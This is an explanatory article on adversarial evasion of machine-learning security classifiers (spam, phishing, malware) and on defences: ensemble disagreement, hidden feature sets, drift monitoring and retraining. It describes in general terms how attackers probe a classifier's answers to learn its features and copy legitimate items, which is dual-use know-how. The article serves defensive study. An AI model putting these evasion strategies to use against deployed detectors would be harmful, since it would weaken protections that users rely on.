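Some attacks will get past any classifier, and the defender then has to notice them and retrain. Sethi and colleagues argue that spreading a decision over many features makes both jobs harder. If a classifier uses every informative feature, a patient attacker can learn from its answers that they all matter and send malicious items that match legitimate ones on each. The defender can't recognise those items from their features, and retraining fails because no rule based on the same features can tell them apart from legitimate ones. Kantchelian and colleagues called this a *data nullification* attack.

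This objection is serious because it applies even when the defence works as intended. Spreading weight evenly across features may delay the first successful attack but still leave the defender worse off afterwards.

### An example with N features

Suppose items have N features, each present or absent. Legitimate items have all of them and malicious items have none. An attacker submits random combinations to a classifier that uses one of four rules:

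| The classifier accepts an item if it has | Chance of accepting a random item | Accepted combinations when N = 9 | Chance that an accepted item is an exact copy of a legitimate one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular feature | 1/2 | 256 of 512 | 1 in 2ᴺ⁻¹ |
| More than half of the features | About 1/2 | 256 of 512 | About 1 in 2ᴺ⁻¹ |
| Every feature | 1 in 2ᴺ | 1 of 512 | Certain |
| At least one feature | All but 1 in 2ᴺ | 511 of 512 | 1 in 2ᴺ − 1 |

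The rule that requires every feature is by far the hardest to get past, but any item that gets past it is a perfect copy. The one-feature rule lets through half of all random items, but with nine features, only one of the 256 combinations it accepts is a perfect copy. Each of the other 255 lacks at least one feature, so the defender can block it by retraining on that feature.

This measure assumes that the attacker guesses at random, and on that assumption the majority rule, which resembles a classifier with even weights, is as safe as the one-feature rule. A methodical attacker can start with an item that has four of the nine features, which the majority rule blocks. Adding any one of the other five gets the item accepted, so those five count. Repeating this from a different set of four shows that the remaining features count too. Eleven queries are enough, and the attacker can then submit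 an item with all nine features. Under the one-feature rule, eight of the features never affect an answer, so no number of queries will reveal that they are informative.

### Experiments with simulated attackers

Sethi and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data, mouse movements of people and bots, phishing websites and two pairs of handwritten digits. The datasets had between 500 and 11,055 items and at most 46 features. The simulated attacker starts from one item and searches outward for others that the classifier accepts. It then produces new items by mixing the accepted ones and adding small changes.

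The first experiment compared ordinary classifiers with *one-class* models, which learn only from legitimate items and block whatever doesn't resemble them. "Overlap" is the share of attack items that fall within the region of legitimate data.

| Data | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, one-class | Overlap, ordinary | Overlap, one-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 2 features | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.67 |
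| Artificial, 10 features | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Mouse movements | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

On average, the one-class models reduced attack success by 0.46 and raised overlap by 0.49. Most of the reduction comes from one artificial dataset, and on the only real dataset attack success fell by 0.11. The overlap figures are also puzzling. The researchers measured overlap with a one-class model that apparently had the same settings as the defender's, so the two columns for one-class models should roughly agree, but for the artificial data with ten features they are 0.04 and 0.67.

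The next experiment is more relevant to even weights. It compared an ensemble of 50 linear SVMs, each trained on a random half of the features, with a single SVM whose penalty favours using few features. Attack success differed by only 0.01 on average. However, more than 90% of attack items got past the ensemble on every dataset, so this attack could hardly have distinguished good designs from bad ones.

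To estimate how easy the successful attacks would be to spot, Sethi and colleagues trained a similar ensemble on the defender's data. They counted an item as disputed if no more than 75% of the ensemble's members agreed on it. They also simulated a more careful attacker, who trains an ensemble on the classifier's answers and keeps an accepted item only if at least 90% of that ensemble agrees. Finally, they withheld a random half of the features from the deployed classifier and repeated the careful attack.

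| Data | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, half withheld | Disputed, basic attack | Disputed, careful attack | Disputed, careful attack with half withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 100% | 100% | 28% | 1% | 17% |
| Mouse movements | 100% | 100% | 19% | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| Phishing | 93.1% | 89.4% | 62% | 19% | 56% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 97.1% | 95.1% | 73% | 22% | 65% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 66% | 16% | 52% |

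Withholding features did not prevent evasion, since about 99% of the attack items still got through. It did make the attack items easier to detect, because the attacker could not learn from the classifier's answers what values the withheld features should have. A second classifier trained only on the withheld features would have caught between a third and two thirds of the attack items, depending on the dataset.

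### Randomised answers

Randomising the answers is another way to keep an attacker from learning the rule. If 80% of an ensemble's members would accept an item, an ordinary ensemble always accepts it, while a randomised one accepts it with probability 0.8. In experiments by Sethi and colleagues, randomising lowered attack success by 22.9% on average.

The attacker can respond by submitting each query five times and keeping only the items that the classifier accepts every time. An item with an 80% chance of acceptance passes all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, while an item that every member of the ensemble accepts always passes. Repetition raised attack success by 16.7%, to within about 5% of its level against an ensemble without randomisation. It requires five times as many queries, but it also leaves the attacker with the items that look most legitimate.

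This was a hard test for randomisation because the simulated attackers were indiscriminate. Sethi and colleagues report that Vorobeychik and Li had already shown that random switching is the best strategy against targeted attacks, but that it is best not to randomise against indiscriminate ones.

### How far the objection reaches

Evenly spread weights are meant to defend against targeted attackers. The simulated attackers had no particular item to get accepted, and their items did not have to remain malicious, so they could copy every feature of legitimate data without penalty. A real spam email has to contain an offer, and malware has to run its code, so a complete copy may be impossible. If it is possible, the features are too weak to support any classifier, whatever its weights.

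The experiments also used one family of attacks and didn't include a classifier with capped weights. They show that a patient attacker can learn to avoid disputed regions, but not that even weights make recovery from a targeted attack harder.

Withholding features helps only against attackers who learn from the classifier's answers. An attacker who imitates ordinary files, as Šrndić and Laskov did, may copy the withheld features without knowing which ones they are. Malware developers also learn from other detectors. According to *Trident* (2026), they often submit early versions to public services such as VirusTotal and revise them until no detector flags them.

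It also gives up some of the protection that even weights provide. With the even ten-feature filter in the earlier example, an attacker has to delete six features from an item that has all ten. If the filter uses only five of the features and its bias is −2.5 instead of −5, three deletions are enough. But a second filter built on the other five would still flag the altered item if the attacker had left those features alone, which gives the defender a better chance of noticing the evasion.

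### Disagreement as a warning

An ensemble can warn of a possible evasion without the defender withholding anything. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, applied this idea to PDFrate, whose score is the share of its decision trees that vote "malicious". They labelled a file uncertain if between 25% and 75% of the trees voted that way, instead of dividing the scores at 50%.

They tested two versions of PDFrate, trained on different collections, on 100,000 PDF files from a real network. One version labeled 1.6% of the legitimate files uncertain, and the other labeled 0.5% uncertain. They then recreated Šrndić and Laskov's mimicry attacks. When the attackers knew the features, the training data and the algorithm, 95 of 100 malicious files would have passed a simple majority vote. With the uncertain category, 33 passed and the other 67 were labeled uncertain. When the attackers knew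 only the features, two passed.

The width of the uncertain range determines how many files someone has to review. These figures are for the better-trained version, against attackers who didn't have its training data:

| Votes treated as uncertain | Legitimate files labelled uncertain | Attack files accepted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84 |
| 35% to 65% | 0.26% | 12 |
| 25% to 75% | 0.46% | 7 |
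| 10% to 90% | 1.27% | 0 |

A service that receives 100,000 legitimate files a day would have to review about 460 of them with the 25% to 75% range and 1,270 with the widest range.

The method fails when the features miss the attack altogether. In one test, the attackers hid a complete malicious PDF in a compressed part of a harmless one. PDFrate didn't decompress that part, and even the better-trained version accepted 81 of 100 such files with high agreement. Both versions easily recognised the hidden file after extraction.

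An ensemble's members also have to use different features. Smutz and Stavrou built ensembles of 100 SVMs and attacked them in two ways. When each SVM used a random 10% of the features, the ensemble flagged 99 of 100 files from one attack and 92 from the other. At 12.5%, it flagged only five and one. When the SVMs were trained on different files but used all the features, the ensemble flagged none. This sensitivity makes the 10% setting hard to trust, especially since the researchers chose it using the same attacks.

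These attacks also predate the defence, and the attackers weren't trying to avoid disagreement. When Sethi and colleagues simulated a careful attacker who did try, the disputed share fell to between 0.2% and 22%. *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that records which branch of each tree an item ends up in and flags the item if that combination is far from any in a reference set. This method can flag an item even when the trees vote unanimously.

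### A hidden second model

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) uses withheld features to detect attacks. The method ranks features by how well each separates the classes, then assigns them alternately to two sets. One set is used to train the model that users query, and the other to train a hidden model whose outputs users never see. An attacker who has learned only the visible model will often fail to fool the hidden one, so a rise in disagreement between the two suggests an attack.

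The system tracks a running average of disagreement:

$$D_t = \lambda D_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, d_t$$

Here dₜ is 1 if the two models disagree on item t and 0 otherwise, and λ is slightly below 1, such as 0.998. The system raises an alarm when the average moves more than three standard deviations from its normal level, which the defender measures on training data.

Suppose the models normally disagree on 4% of items, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and disagree on 60% of attack items. If attacks suddenly make up half the traffic, the average will pass the alarm level of 7% after about 57 items. If attacks make up only 1%, the average will settle at about 4.6% and never trigger the alarm. The average can therefore reveal a large campaign, but catching a single targeted email requires reviewing individual disagreements.

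Sethi and Kantardzic simulated streams of 20,000 items, half of them malicious, with an attack starting halfway through. A monitor that tracked disagreement within the visible ensemble missed the attack on all four datasets, and accuracy over the whole stream was 68% to 74%. The hidden model detected the attack every time. With retraining, overall accuracy was 85% to 97%, and the defender had to label only 2.5% to 5% of the items. Checking every label immediately would have raised accuracy to 94% to 98%.

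The comparison favours the hidden model because the simulated attacker filtered out items using an ensemble much like the one in the failed monitor, and had no legitimate data to copy the hidden features from. Still, the accuracy loss from dividing the features can be small. On a spam dataset with 499 features, a classifier using all of them was 96.2% accurate, and one using only the worse half was 95.9% accurate. On phishing data, the figures were 96.3% and 92.1%.

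The hidden set can be smaller than half. With 10% of the features hidden, detection still worked but produced more false alarms on two datasets. Sethi and Kantardzic recommend hiding 25% to 50% of the important features.

### Choosing what to label and retraining

An alarm is useful only if someone can identify the suspicious items. Malicious items are usually rare, so a random sample may contain hardly any. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore take up to half of the sample from items on which the two models disagree. In a simulation where 5% of the traffic was malicious and the defender could label 25 items, 48% of the labelled items were malicious, compared with 4% in a random sample. The F1 score rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

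Smutz and Stavrou found a similar benefit on real files. Of the 10,000 new PDF files available for retraining, PDFrate rated 200 as uncertain or malicious. Adding only those 200 to the training set raised the number of legitimate files that PDFrate confidently accepted from 98,076 to 99,506, out of about 99,700. Adding all 10,000 raised it to 99,540. However, after either kind of retraining, 14 of the 273 malicious files fell just below the 50% mark, within the uncertain range.

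Specialised drift detectors can also choose items for review, but attackers may be able to evade them. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked a malware classifier and its drift detector together. The simulated attacker knew 10% of the training data and could only increase feature values. To succeed, an altered item had to pass the classifier and stay out of the 500 most unusual items, which a person would inspect.

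Larger changes almost always helped the attacker against the classifier alone. On Windows programs, the evasion success rate rose from 78% to 100% as the limit on changes increased. Larger changes could backfire against CADE, a detector that measures how far an item is from the centre of each known class, because heavily altered malware no longer resembled anything in the training data. Transcendent, in this study, measured distance from the boundary between the classes, so a very unusual item could still look safe if it was far on the legitimate side. A defender worried about evasion therefore has reason to include a detector that, like CADE, measures distance from known classes. The review budget of 500 items was generous, equal to 8% of a month's Windows programs and 12% of the Android apps.

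Retraining on recent items doesn't by itself stop the next attack. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* studied a Windows malware detector that adapted to new data every month. Attackers who knew the model and changed its input features directly evaded it every time. An attack that rewrote real programs using only the detector's scores succeeded 13% of the time. Further training on altered items reduced these rates to as little as 3.2% and 5.1%, but training against one attack didn't protect against the other.

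For the attack on real programs, training on altered versions of the newest malware was enough. Altering the older malware as well lowered the attack's success rate a little further, to 3.2%, but reduced malware detection by 32% to 44% and made training take 77 times as long.

### A deployment procedure

A defender can combine these methods as follows.

1. Divide the features into a visible set and a hidden set, with 25% to 50% of the important ones hidden. Keep features that tend to change together in the same set, or an attacker who changes one will fool both models. If either model is too inaccurate alone, use all the features in one ensemble and rely on its internal disagreement.
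2. Train both models, with capped weights if sparse attacks are likely. Repeat the evasion tests on the visible model, since it now has fewer features.
3. Measure normal disagreement on legitimate and malicious items held back from training. Set the alarm level for the running average, and choose how many individual items to review according to the staff available.
4. Return only the visible model's label, not its score. If operators immediately block every item on which the models disagree, attackers can learn the hidden features from what gets blocked. Acting in batches gives less away but lets some attacks through in the meantime, which may be unacceptable for malware.
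5. After an alarm, label a sample drawn half from disputed items and half from the rest. Use evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier's features, such as running a file in a sandbox or asking an analyst.
6. Check whether accuracy on the labelled items has really fallen. If it hasn't, treat the alarm as false and keep the current models.
7. Screen the new items for poisoning before retraining. Sethi and Kantardzic left attacks on labelling and retraining to future work, and an attacker who can trigger alarms at will can influence what the defender labels. Mix old and new data so that the models don't forget earlier attacks, and add altered versions of the newest malicious items.
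8. Keep the same division of features if both models are still accurate. Redividing them improved accuracy by about two percentage points on average over five successive simulated attacks, but it moves hidden features into the visible model, where an attacker can learn them.
9. Attack the retrained models before release, measure normal disagreement again and keep the previous version in case the new one performs worse.
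10. If malicious items now match legitimate ones on both sets of features, stop retraining on those features. The defender needs new ones, and until they are ready, suspicious items need a slower check such as a sandbox.
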